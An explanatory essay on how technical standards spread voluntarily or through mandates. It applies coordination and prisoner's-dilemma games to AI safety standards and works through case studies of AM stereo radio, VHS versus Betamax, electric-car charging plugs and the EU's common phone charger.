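# How technical standards for AI safety emerge, converge or require mandates

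## What technical standards are and why some spread without a law

A technical standard is a written specification for how a product, process or test should be done, meant for repeated use by many organisations. Screw threads and Wi-Fi signals both follow standards. Most standards are not legally binding at first. Some still spread through whole industries, while others go unused until an insurer, a large customer or a government makes it expensive to ignore them. Companies and committees are now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Whether these spread without such pressure depends largely on how much a firm gains by following a standard and how much it gains by leaving that to its competitors.

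Legal definitions of a standard are narrower than the everyday one. The European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a voluntary specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted. The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the umbrella body for standards in the United States, explains that World Trade Organization rules similarly separate voluntary "standards" from mandatory "technical regulations", and that people often confuse the two. The broader, everyday definition suits AI better because AI companies write some of the most important rules themselves, without any recognised body.

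A voluntary standard is one that no law requires anyone to follow, though buyers, insurers or courts may still expect compliance. A mandate is a legal requirement to meet a standard or an outcome, backed by penalties or exclusion from the market. Standards that committees adopt by consensus do not bind anyone, as Kerry points out in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), but governments can make them mandatory by writing them into law.

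### Compatibility and safety

A table lamp depends on two kinds of standard. The screw thread in the bulb socket follows a compatibility standard, which lets products work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt it too. A lamp maker who chooses an odd thread will sell few lamps, because no shop stocks a bulb that fits. The insulation on the wiring follows a safety standard, which limits harm, and much of its benefit may go to people other than the firm that pays for it. The buyer cannot see whether the insulation is thick enough, and the upstairs neighbour, who would also suffer from a fire, has no part in the purchase. A maker who uses too little insulation saves money on every lamp and may never hear of any harm it causes.

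Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, estimate that compatibility standards make up roughly 43 percent of all American National Standards and that much of the rest covers safety and performance measurement. They also cite an estimate that a typical laptop implements 250 to 500 compatibility standards.

The economics of that first group goes back to *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985). A network externality is the benefit that one person's purchase brings to other users of the same product. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful as more people own one. The benefit can also be indirect. A popular computer attracts more software, and more mechanics know how to repair a popular car.

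### How standards arise

A product can become a standard by winning the market. Drawing on earlier work with the economic historian Paul David, Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, distinguishes sponsored standards, which a firm owns and promotes, from unsponsored ones, such as the QWERTY keyboard. Unsponsored standards tend to spread by bandwagon. Buyers hold off while the network is small, then rush in once it looks like the winner, and the earliest adopters' choices can bind everyone who comes later. Sponsored standards produce open contests. When Blu-ray competed with HD-DVD to become the high-definition disc format, Sony put a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to build a following, and the film studios helped defeat HD-DVD. Farrell and Simcoe note that such contests can be quick, but that they strand buyers who backed the loser and give everyone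 else a reason to wait.

Firms can instead negotiate through a standards body, an organisation whose committees write standards. Examples are ISO, which works internationally, CEN-CENELEC, which works in Europe, and ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers. Consensus in such a body seldom means unanimity. According to Farrell and Simcoe, most accredited American bodies require a super-majority vote and a formal response to every good-faith objection. Standards bodies typically cannot enforce the result, but their vote signals that members intend to adopt the standard, which may be enough to get a compatibility standard adopted.

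Governments can also choose a standard. The US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the switch from analogue to digital television, and governments decide which side of the road people drive on. Farrell and Simcoe consider this fairly uncontroversial when the gains from everyone using the same standard are large and there is little left to invent. In highly technical fields, they worry that governments may lack expertise, that industry may capture the process, and that a country may lock itself into the design its officials happen to pick.

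Farrell and Simcoe instead count four routes. They group governments with any player strong enough to impose a standard, such as Wal-Mart when it committed to one specification for radio tags on goods, and they add converters, which let firms manage without agreeing on a standard. Real cases mix these routes, and European Union law has a mixture built in. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the EU lists in its Official Journal. EU law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirement it covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity. The government sets the goal and the standards body supplies the detail. Kerry estimates that these Commission-initiated standards make up only 20% of standards in the EU. In the United States, industry leads and the government mostly convenes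 and takes part, while in China state agencies organise the companies that draft standards.

Leaving technical details to committees has a drawback that matters more for AI than for screw threads. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures rely on standards bodies because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. They also argue that many choices about AI are choices about values, and that industry committees aren't accountable to voters.

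### A game in which firms want to match

Two firms are about to launch products that could work together. Firm 1 prefers design A and Firm 2 prefers design B. The first number in each cell is Firm 1's payoff and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 picks A | Firm 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1987) used it to study how firms choose standards. Farrell and Simcoe give a general version in which each firm earns a shared benefit from matching, plus a private bonus if its own design wins. In the table, the shared benefit is 2 and the bonus is 1.

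If both firms have settled on A, Firm 2 stays there even though it prefers B, because moving alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Firm 1 stays at B for the same reason if both have settled there. Nobody has to inspect or fine the firms, because either one would lower its own payoff by breaking the standard.

Matching is hard if the firms must choose at the same moment without talking, because neither can be sure what the other will do. In one equilibrium, both firms randomise, each picking its own favourite three times in five. They then fail to match 52% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would have had by giving way. In the model in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, a committee where the firms meet produces a match more often than a market in which one firm moves first and hopes the other follows. The committee also does better overall, even though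 it is slower.

A payment can also settle the firms' disagreement. Firm 1 could pay Firm 2 0.5 to accept A, leaving each with 2.5. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue more broadly that ownership and contracts can resolve many supposed network externalities, so economists have been too quick to call them market failures. They also doubt the usual story that QWERTY beat a better keyboard. If they are right, the case for government action on compatibility standards is even weaker.

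The game assumes that both firms want to match, but a dominant firm may not. Katz and Shapiro write a buyer's gain from a product as r + v(y) − p, where r is the product's basic value to that buyer, v(y) is the value of belonging to a network expected to have y users, and p is the price. Each additional user raises v(y), but by less than the one before. Suppose one firm has 80 of a market's 100 users and its rival has 20. If their products become compatible, every user belongs to a network of 100. The large firm's product improves by v(100) − v(80) and the small firm's by v(100) − v(20), which is much more, so the large firm faces a stronger competitor. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would leave society better off. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits.

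In the table, that means a higher payoff to the large firm from a mismatch. If that payoff is 4, matching is no longer stable. The large firm does best with whichever design the small firm has not picked, and the small firm keeps switching to match it. Greenstein gives the example of IBM's role in blocking the ASCII character standard for mainframe computers. Compatibility standards can spread without a law, but the prediction that they will is weakest where one firm already has most of the customers.

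### A game in which each firm holds back

The same two firms might instead be deciding whether to adopt a safety standard that costs each adopter 3. Each adoption raises public trust in the whole industry, and that extra trust is worth 2 to each firm, whether or not it adopted the standard.

| | Firm 2 adopts | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

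If both firms adopt, each receives 2 + 2 in trust and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If only Firm 1 adopts, it receives 2 and pays 3, for a net loss of 1, while Firm 2 receives 2 without paying. Whatever Firm 2 does, Firm 1 is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt, and the same is true for Firm 2. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither firm adopts and both end at 0, although both would prefer to adopt together and gain 1 each.

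Adding firms makes the problem worse. With ten firms on the same terms, each would end up with 20 − 3 = 17 if all adopted the standard, but each would still gain 1 by dropping out. The table also leaves out gains and losses to anyone other than the firms, such as the neighbour upstairs from the lamp.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, used the contrast between these two games to explain which standards call for private governance and which call for public governance. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, applied it to AI. He called standards that firms follow out of self-interest "network standards" and those that need an institution to enforce them "enforced standards". Cihon thought enforcement would be hardest for standards far removed from ordinary market transactions, and expected no safety standard for basic AI research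 to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

A large enough expected penalty for staying out would change the answer. Let E be that penalty, the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the other firm adopts, staying out yields 2 − E and adopting yields 1. If the other firm does not adopt, staying out yields −E and adopting yields −1. In both cases, adopting is better if E is above 1. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 10; if they catch half, it has to exceed 2.

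The threshold is the gap between what the standard costs the firm (3) and what the firm gains from its own adoption (2), regardless of how much damage an accident would cause. The push needed therefore grows with the cost of the standard, and a small one can be enough when the standard is cheap.

Liability, insurance and buyers can also push firms to adopt a standard without a regulator. A firm that skips the standard may expect to pay more in damages when something goes wrong. An insurer may charge it a higher premium or refuse to cover it. Buyers who can see which products are safe may pay more for them. If adopting the standard costs the firm 1, any of these incentives can replace a fine when it is worth more than 1. Smaller incentives can also add up to more than the cost, as when 0.4 from liability, 0.3 from insurance and 0.4 from sales come to 1.1. But liability works only if courts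 can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can pay. Insurers need a record of losses before they can price a risk with any confidence, and buyers will pay more readily for their own safety than for a stranger's.

Buyers also need a way to tell whether a product or organisation meets a standard, and they usually rely on certification, a check by an outside party. Cihon reports that the environmental management standard ISO 14001 had spread to 171 countries by 2017, with more than 360,000 certifications, even though the process can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Firms paid because the certificate improved their reputation, particularly with environmental regulators. How much a certificate tells buyers depends on the quality of the check behind it, and workshops that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, co-organised in 2022 led to a recommendation for accreditation bodies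 to keep certifiers of AI standards consistent with one another.

An industry can also impose the penalty itself through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without legal powers. If the body can impose a penalty greater than 1, through a fine or expulsion, the arithmetic works as before. But members who dislike the fine may leave or vote for a softer one, so the outcome depends largely on whether there is a backstop, meaning a regulator or law that can step in if self-regulation fails.

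Firms can also keep to a standard without an outside penalty, because they meet year after year, whereas the table describes a single encounter. If each firm adopts the standard for as long as the other does and stops for good if the other stops, a firm that cheats gains 1 this year (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 in every later year. Cheating does not pay if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. That is not a demanding condition for a handful of large, long-lived companies, so a few leading AI developers could plausibly hold to a safety standard by themselves. However, each firm must be able to tell whether the other has really adopted it.

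### Paper, practice and dates

That requirement makes it necessary to distinguish two kinds of convergence. Firms converge on paper when they publish or endorse similar rules, and in practice when tests, audits or outcomes show that they do the same things. The difference hardly matters for a compatibility standard, because people quickly notice a plug that does not fit, but it can be very large for a safety standard. Suppose that publishing a promise costs a firm 0.1, keeping it costs another 3, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has been kept. The firm gains 2 in trust either way, but it spends 0.1 if it only publishes the promise and 3.1 if it also keeps it. Without checks, one should expect plenty of convergence on paper and little in practice.

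Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model crosses a danger threshold. Two companies can publish frameworks with nearly the same wording and still test their models very differently.

Speed matters as well as direction. Hadfield and Clark use the established name "pacing problem" for the lag between innovation in industry laboratories and governance by politicians and officials. To measure such lags in the same way for boilers, phone chargers and AI models takes four dates:

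- **Need documented:** someone puts the problem on the public record, for example in an accident inquiry or an official study.
- **First written standard:** a company, committee or government publishes a specification that others could follow.
- **Most of the market complying:** the majority of products or firms meet the standard in practice, and not only on paper.
- **Mandate in force:** the legal requirement begins to bind, which may be years after the vote that created it.

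A time lag is the interval between two of these dates. Complaints about slow standards usually concern only part of the full process. For example, *Standards development strategies under incomplete information* (David and Monroe, 1994) examines why committees take so long to publish recommendations after receiving a task. That interval excludes the years before the committee receives the task and the years between publication and firms adopting the recommendations.

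The dates need not fall in the order of the list, and some industries never reach the last one. Their order helps show whether an industry needed a law to converge. An industry that documents a need in year 0, publishes a standard in year 4, mostly complies by year 9 and comes under a mandate in year 15 looks like one that converged without a law. If the mandate arrives in year 9 and most firms comply only in year 15, the law probably caused much of the compliance. But firms often comply early when they can see a law coming. If legislators had already drafted the mandate in year 7, compliance in year 9 is weak evidence that the firms would have complied without it.

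## AM stereo radio, video recorders and electric-car plugs: formats chosen by the market

Compatibility standards should be relatively easy to settle without a law, but firms often wait instead of choosing a design, an option missing from a game in which two firms must pick A or B. American radio stations and radio makers waited through most of the 1980s for an AM stereo format. Makers of video recorders went ahead with competing formats, and one drove out the other in about thirteen years. American carmakers split over charging plugs for a decade and then quickly moved to a single design.

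### AM stereo radio

AM is the older of the two main kinds of radio broadcasting. It had 70 percent of American listeners in 1973, but by 1985 FM, which had carried stereo since the early 1960s, had 70 percent (*FCC Policy on AM Stereo Standards to Marketplace*, 1988). Adding stereo looked like a way for AM to win back some listeners.

Three companies proposed AM stereo in 1958 and 1959 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. The FCC turned them down in 1961, saying it saw "little evidence of public need or industry desire". It opened a new inquiry in 1977, and by 1980 five systems were competing for approval, from Harris, Magnavox, Motorola, Belar and a partnership of Kahn and Hazeltine. The commissioners first leaned towards Magnavox and then backed away, a reversal that Braun (1994) treats at length in *AM Stereo and the FCC*. Kahn and Hazeltine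 argued for letting the systems compete in the market. In March 1982 the Commission agreed, leaving the choice of a broadcast technology to the market for the first time, and called its decision a "bold, new step".

That July the magazine Audio (1982) reported that at least six leading car-audio companies had built prototype receivers. But a station needed new transmitting equipment and a listener needed a new radio, and each was of little use without the other.

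Suppose converting costs a station 1 unit and brings in 1.8 units if listeners' radios can decode the signal, and nothing if they can't. With five equally likely systems, the station can expect to bring in 0.36 units. With two, it can expect 0.9, which is still a loss. Converting makes financial sense only if the station thinks its chosen system has at least a 56 percent chance of winning (1 ÷ 1.8). A radio maker faces a similar calculation, and neither side's odds improve until someone on the other side spends money. In this example, an early decision by the FCC would have turned the station's expected loss into a gain of 0.8 units.

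The FCC's *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, a short chronology, also attributes the delay to broadcasters and receiver makers not wanting to invest in a system that might lose. Long lawsuits, mainly between Kahn and Motorola, made the winner even harder to guess.

Radios that could decode both of the leading systems would have removed much of the risk. Adams, Haakinson and colleagues tested such radios for the US Department of Commerce in *Performance of Single and Multiple System AM Stereo Decoder Receivers* (1987). They found that a chip that decoded both Kahn's system and Motorola's C-Quam worked about as well as a good single-system chip. American carmakers nevertheless fitted radios that decoded only one system. Experts had warned Adams and colleagues that dual decoders might cost too much to design and make.

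In October 1992, Congress passed a law giving the FCC one year to adopt a single AM stereo standard. The Commission found 591 stations broadcasting in C-Quam, 37 in Harris's system and fewer than 20 in Kahn's. Twenty-six manufacturers built C-Quam into at least one radio, and none used Kahn's system. Consumers had already bought 24 million C-Quam receivers. The FCC adopted C-Quam on 25 October 1993, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Adopts Single Standard for AM Stereo Broadcasting*.

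The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Rules to Establish a Single AM Radio Stereophonic* (1994) defends the choice of C-Quam on the ground that twelve years of open competition had produced enough convergence. More than nine in ten of the stations that had picked a system had picked C-Quam. The Commission wrote this defence after discovering that it had overlooked twenty comments, all of them against C-Quam. But fewer than 650 stations had picked any system. The FCC (1992) counted more than 11,000 American radio stations, AM and FM together, and even against the nearly 4,000 AM stations of 1961, 650 is only about one in six. One objector, Broadcast Devices, argued that C-Quam's reach was too small to make it a de facto standard. The FCC disagreed, but the station counts support the objection.

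The 1993 rule specified which system stations had to use if they broadcast in stereo, but it did not require stereo, and most AM stations never adopted it. It is hard to say how much the format war was to blame, because music was leaving AM for FM anyway and the FCC may have been right in 1961 that the benefits of AM stereo were small. Stereo television offers a rough comparison. An industry committee agreed on one system, the FCC approved it in 1984, and broadcasters adopted it widely within two years. But television was not losing its audience to a rival that already had stereo, so the comparison somewhat overstates what the committee's agreement achieved.

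### VHS and Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax home video recorder in 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed in 1976 with VHS, whose tapes did not fit Sony's machines. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give each format's share of their combined production:

| Year | Beta | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% | 0% |
| 1977 | 56% | 44% |
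| 1978 | 40% | 60% |
| 1981 | 32% | 68% |
| 1984 | 20% | 80% |
| 1985 | 8% | 92% |
| 1988 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Beta's market share fell every year, but its sales rose every year until 1984 because the whole market was growing fast. As a result, factories made about 98 percent of all Beta recorders (25.6 million of 26.2 million) in or after 1978, the year VHS took the lead, so most Beta buyers chose the format when it was already losing.

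Cusumano and colleagues found no lasting difference between Betamax and VHS in price, features or picture quality. They attributed the outcome largely to how Sony and JVC treated other manufacturers. Sony had begun preparing its factory before it asked JVC and JVC's much larger parent, Matsushita, to adopt Betamax. It turned Hitachi away in July 1975 and did not want to build machines for other brands to sell. JVC supplied machines to other brands, let its partners help refine the design and signed up most of the big European names. Playing time also mattered. The first Betamax recorded for one hour, and the American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and had a four-hour version in two months.

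By 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's production capacity for video recorders. Film rental secured its win in the 1980s, because shops stocked the format that most customers owned, which led new customers to buy it too. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988, and JVC did not earn much from the victory because it had shared the technology openly.

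*Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) simulated the US market and found no critical mass of users that made the shift to VHS irreversible. Sony's countermoves interrupted that shift only temporarily, but if Park's finding is right, the VHS firms could not rely on their early lead alone.

The VHS group was big enough to promote both recorders and tapes. Matsushita could build more recorders than all other Japanese makers combined, and in 1978 RCA gave buyers two recorded cassettes with each machine. Motorola won over the radio makers but had no comparable way to get thousands of separate stations to adopt its AM stereo system.

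### Electric-car plugs

In the United States, every brand of electric car used compatible equipment for slow charging, but fast charging, which can fill a battery to 80 percent in half an hour, had three incompatible systems. Nissan and its Japanese partners developed CHAdeMO in 2010. Tesla announced its Supercharger network, with its own plug, in September 2012. Other carmakers, working through the engineering society SAE, published the Combined Charging System (CCS) the next month. Scientific American compared two of the rival systems to incompatible videotapes.

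The European Union chose a standard fast-charging plug by law. Its alternative-fuels directive of October 2014 required new fast chargers to include a CCS connector, though operators could add others. The directive set 18 November 2017 as the start date, though Li (2019), in *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market*, gives 2018. Tesla fitted its Model 3 with a CCS socket when it brought the car to Europe in 2019. The EU has since made a common charger compulsory for phones too.

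The United States left the choice of charging plug to the carmakers. Li used American data for 2011 to 2015 to model how drivers choose cars and how carmakers decide where to build charging stations, then simulated those five years with one plug instead of three. In the simulation, drivers were about $500 million better off, and carmakers sold about 100,000 more electric vehicles, a rise of 20.8 percent.

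With a single plug, firms also built 2.8 percent fewer charging locations, but this was mostly not a loss. With three plugs, each firm put its stations in the same profitable cities as its rivals. When Li held the number of stations fixed and let firms move them, a single plug raised the number of urban areas with at least one station from 179 to 339, out of 365. A planner who cared only about total welfare would have built 17.7 percent fewer locations than the firms did, because part of the firms' investment duplicated what a rival had already built.

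The $500 million is a rough estimate at best, because the simulations hold car prices and battery ranges fixed. The model does get some support from a real price. In the model, access to CHAdeMO stations was worth $426 to the average Tesla driver, close to the $450 Tesla charged for an adapter that gave that access.

The study also helps explain why the carmakers did not agree sooner. Nissan would have lost about $200 million under a single plug. Its drivers had more than three times as many fast-charging stations as drivers on either of the other systems, and compatibility would have opened those stations to other carmakers' customers. Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts that the firm with the largest network will be reluctant to accept compatibility.

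By 2022 Tesla had the largest charging network and sold most of the country's battery cars. That November it published its connector design as the North American Charging Standard (NACS). Ford announced on 25 May 2023 that it would switch to the Tesla plug. By July, according to ABI Research's *CCS Is Dead in North America as Tesla’s NACS Plug Takes Over*, the companies behind more than 80 percent of 2022 US battery-car sales, Tesla included, had adopted it. SAE published the design as a standard, J3400, in December. ABI Research says poor service at other charging networks helped drive the switch. Switching was also cheap, because the two plugs share a communications protocol and a simple adapter connects them. Tesla's adapter cost $175, and Ford planned to give its existing customers one free.

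Federal subsidies also influenced this outcome. In February 2023 the Biden administration published the rules for a $5 billion charging programme. Canary Media's *Will universally compatible EV chargers ever be a reality in the US?* explains that stations taking the money had to use standards-based equipment that could serve every driver. At the time that meant CCS plugs, so Tesla had a strong financial incentive to open its network to other makes. However, no law required carmakers to fit a particular socket.

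Three years later, the changeover is well along in new cars but much less so at charging stations. AutoTechInsight's *General Motors plans to move all EVs to native NACS charging ports* reports that all of GM's electric cars for the 2027 model year should have the new port, while most of its 2026 models still need an adapter. Kelley Blue Book lists nearly every major brand as having access to NACS chargers in early 2026, by adapter or built-in port. At the end of 2025, though, 75 percent of the fast-charging ports outside Tesla's network were still CCS and only 5 percent were NACS, according to The Truth About Cars' *EV Fast-Charging Ports Grow by 30,000 as EV Sales Fall Off*. *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the country now has 80,964 public fast-charging ports, and converting the older ones will take time. Mobility Engineering's *DC Fast-Charging Adapters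 Are a Transition Strategy, Not a Stopgap* (2026) forecasts that the two plugs will coexist for several years.

The overlap between plugs causes drivers small inconveniences. *A 2026 Ioniq 5 Driver Planned Around Electrify America* (Washington, 2026) describes a New Jersey driver who replaced a CCS car with a newer NACS version of the same model. The driver forgot the adapter for a CCS station, then got an error at a Tesla station with the battery at 20 percent. The settlement on these plugs may also still need defending. In November 2026 the Canadian government urged carmakers to stay with NACS and the North American version of CCS, a few months before it expected Chinese manufacturers to arrive. *Ottawa urges automakers to stick with NACS, CCS1 charging* (Vorano, 2026) reports that the advice is not binding.

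Tesla could win broad adoption for its plug, as Motorola could not for its AM stereo system, because Tesla both made cars and ran chargers. A carmaker that adopted the plug immediately gained access to a large working network and did not have to guess what other companies would do. Where no firm has such a strong position on both sides of a market, adoption is more likely to stall, as it did with AM stereo.

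### When the regulator picks badly

The FCC's first choice of a colour television system is the classic example of officials choosing the wrong standard. In October 1950 it approved a system from the broadcaster CBS. The public already owned millions of black-and-white sets, which could not show CBS's colour programmes even in black and white without extra equipment. Manufacturers had little wish to build sets for the system. CBS began regular colour broadcasts in 1951 and stopped within months, when the government asked the industry to suspend colour-set production during the Korean War. Inglis (1990) covers the episode in *Behind the Tube* under the heading "CBS Color Is Stillborn". In December 1953 the FCC reversed itself and approved an industry committee's system, which let older sets show colour broadcasts in black and white.

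The Commission had chosen while engineers were still improving the alternatives. Besen and Johnson (1986), in *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry*, advise against mandatory standards when technologies are changing rapidly, as they were then. But they also conclude that formal standard setting, by a government or a private body, may be especially important where users don't know one another's preferences and no technology is clearly better, which fairly describes AM stereo in 1982.

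Officials have come close to other doubtful choices. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry suggested in 1976 that JVC adopt Betamax, and the American charging rules of February 2023 favoured CCS three months before Ford abandoned it. But a wrong choice in either case would probably have done only modest harm, because when the options are close, having a common standard matters more than having the best one. The two video formats were nearly equal in quality, and Europe has managed well with CCS. In 1961 the FCC chose an FM stereo system that was more prone to noise than its main rival, and FM still went on to take most of AM's audience.

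Colour television was different because the CBS system made existing sets useless for the new broadcasts, but even there the correction took only three years, partly because hardly anyone had bought a CBS colour set. Reversing a bad standard after millions of people have paid for it would be far more expensive. A regulator can lower that risk by waiting for the market to show a preference, as the FCC did with C-Quam, but by 1993 choosing an AM stereo standard could bring little benefit. The European charging rule seems a better compromise because it guaranteed drivers one connector at every new station and left operators free to add another.

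### The dates

| | AM stereo | Car plugs, United States | Car plugs, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Need documented** | 1977 (FCC inquiry) | Early 2010s | 2014 at the latest |
| **First written standard** | By 1980, five rival systems | 2010–2012, three rival systems; J3400 in 2023 | By 2014 |
| **Most of the market complying** | Never | Carmakers committed in 2023; most chargers outside Tesla's network had not changed by the end of 2025 | About 2019 for new cars |
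| **Mandate in force** | 1993, only for stations that chose stereo | None | November 2017, for new fast chargers |

AM stereo took 16 years to go from an inquiry to a single standard, and American carmakers took about 11 years to go from three published plugs to one. The EU's requirement took effect three years after the directive, but the law was probably not the only reason for the speed, because several large European carmakers already backed CCS.

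## Phone chargers in Europe: from a voluntary agreement to a legal requirement

Before 2009, a European who changed phones usually had to change chargers too. Phone makers used more than 30 types, and few worked with another brand's phones. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first asked the makers to fix this by voluntary agreement. Most new phones complied within about two years, but getting the same socket on every new phone took nearly sixteen years and required a law.

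### An agreement made under threat

In March 2009 the Commission told manufacturers to adopt a common charger voluntarily or face legislation. Ten companies, including Nokia, Samsung and Apple, signed a memorandum of understanding that June, and four more had joined by February 2010. *Study on the Impact of the MoU on Harmonisation of Chargers* (Vencovsky, Fleet and colleagues, 2014), an evaluation for the Commission, reports that the signatories held over 90 percent of the EU phone market. The signatories promised a common charger from 2011 for new "data-enabled" models, meaning phones that can exchange files with a computer.

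The companies chose Micro-USB, a small plug that some of them already used. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies wrote the detailed specification and published it in December 2010, eighteen months after the memorandum. They could work quickly because the USB standards already covered most of the engineering.

The memorandum also had an adaptor clause, which let a phone without a Micro-USB socket comply if its maker made an adaptor available. The clause did not require the adaptor to be free or in the box. Apple could therefore sign and keep its own connector. It introduced a new one, Lightning, in 2012, and the Commission confirmed the next year that Apple had met its obligations.

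An example with invented numbers helps explain why the threat of a law produced an agreement that allowed adaptors. Suppose a new connector would cost a company 10, including lost sales of accessories, while offering an adaptor would cost 0.5. If the company thinks refusing to sign would create a 30 percent chance of a law requiring the new connector, refusing has an expected cost of 3. The company will sign an agreement that asks for an adaptor, but not one that asks for a new connector. Even if the law were certain, the company would have no reason to prefer signing the stricter agreement, since either would cost it 10. Companies that already planned to use Micro-USB would sign either version, so the Commission had to accept terms that suited the company with the most to lose in order to get every signature.

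### What the agreement achieved

Vencovsky and colleagues checked the sockets of more than 400 phone models and estimated what share of phones in the EU complied:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New data-enabled phones** | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| **All new phones** | 66% | 81% | 93% |
| **All phones in use** | 49% | 65% | 80% |

These figures include phones that complied only because an adaptor was on sale. Apple shipped about 14 percent of the EU's phones in 2013, so at most about 79 percent of new phones had a Micro-USB socket. The great majority of people whose phones needed an adaptor never bought one. Convergence was therefore good, but the figures overstate it. Most small European phone makers that had not signed the agreement also moved to Micro-USB, as expected with a compatibility standard.

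The agreement did much less to reduce waste. A common charger saves materials only if people stop getting a new one with every phone, but manufacturers included one with all but 0.02 percent of the phones they shipped from 2011 to 2013. Vencovsky and colleagues estimate that people bought 6 to 21 million fewer separate chargers over those years, saving 400 to 1,300 tonnes of raw materials.

The Commission later wrote that the rest of the world had followed the memorandum "almost globally". Vencovsky and colleagues looked at China, Japan, South Korea and the United States and concluded that the memorandum was probably a "very minor factor" in those countries' move to Micro-USB. Their view is more convincing, partly because China and South Korea had their own charger standards. The threat of a law may therefore deserve only part of the credit inside Europe, since phone makers were adopting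 the same plug in places where nobody had threatened them with one.

### Why the second agreement failed

The memorandum expired at the end of 2012. Eight companies extended it for a year and five of them extended it again, to the end of 2014. In 2014 the EU passed its Radio Equipment Directive, which called for a "renewed effort" to develop a common charger. The directive let the Commission require devices to work with common chargers, but did not clearly let it choose one connector. The Commission went back to negotiating.

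By then the USB industry group had published the standard for USB-C, a reversible plug that can carry much more power than Micro-USB. In March 2018 the phone industry offered to move smartphones to USB-C gradually. But the offer would have counted a cable with USB-C at one end and a company's own plug at the other as compliant. Apple could have kept Lightning without even selling an adaptor, and other companies could have continued selling Micro-USB phones.

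The European Commission rejected the offer. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) describes the offer as weaker than the 2009 commitment and blames opposition from major companies. Members of the European Parliament complained of "vetoes of strong market players". Nine years had passed since the ultimatum without a law, and the threat of one was presumably less credible than before. The Commission even feared that its inaction might encourage other manufacturers to introduce their own connectors.

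Apple had a commercial reason to resist a common connector. According to the European Commission, cables with a company's own connector cost up to 2.6 times as much as ordinary USB cables. People who used these proprietary cables also bought more cables, 0.73 per person over two years compared with an average of 0.51.

### The law and its estimated benefits

In January 2020 the Parliament called for binding rules, and the Commission published a first study of the options. According to Trinomics, one of the consultancies behind it, the study's finding on connectors was that requiring USB-C on every phone would do the most for convenience and very little for the environment. The European Commission's internal note *Common charger* records that officials then decided that a rule on the connector alone would not be enough. They added a rule on selling phones without chargers, and this delayed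 the proposal.

The impact assessment compares several packages of rules with a future without a law. These are its estimates for phones alone, as yearly averages for 2024 to 2030:

| | Consumer savings | Industry and retail turnover | Charger waste | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **USB-C socket only** | €549 million | −€410 million | +0.8% | +1.6% |
| **Common fast charging and labels** | €168 million | −€137 million | −0.3% | −0.9% |
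| **Fast charging, labels and phones sold without chargers** | About zero | +€166 million | −3.8% | −12.1% |
| **All of these** | €211 million | +€30 million | −4.2% | −13.1% |

On its own, the socket rule slightly increases waste, because USB-C cables are heavier than the ones they replace. Nearly all of the environmental gain comes from selling phones without a charger. But requiring this would also remove most of consumers' savings, since many would buy a charger anyway at the shop price, about 2.2 times the wholesale price.

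The Commission chose the full package and extended it to other devices, which raised the estimated savings to €246 million a year, or roughly 55 cents per EU resident. The estimate leaves out what Apple would spend on redesigning its phones, because the Commission could not find out the amount.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) requires a USB-C socket on phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other kinds of device from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from 28 April 2026. The Commission proposed the law on 23 September 2021, and the EU published it on 7 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. Anyone who sells a device with a charger must also offer it without one. Devices that charge at more than 15 watts must support USB Power Delivery, a shared fast-charging method, but makers may add their own methods if these do not interfere with it.

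### Does a fixed connector freeze innovation?

Apple objected that a law naming one connector would discourage companies from inventing better ones. Copenhagen Economics' *United in diversity* (2022) estimates the harm to innovation at €1.5 billion and the environmental benefit at €13 million. That comparison leaves out consumer savings, and any figure for the value of connectors that nobody has invented is close to a guess.

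Copenhagen Economics' *A common sense approach to the ‘common charger’ proposed EU regulation* makes a narrower and better argument. It accepts the rules on separate sale, fast charging and labels, but proposes standardising the socket on the charger instead of the one on the phone. People could then keep their charger and change only the cable. However, most chargers already worked this way, so the proposal would have done little for someone who needed to borrow a cable.

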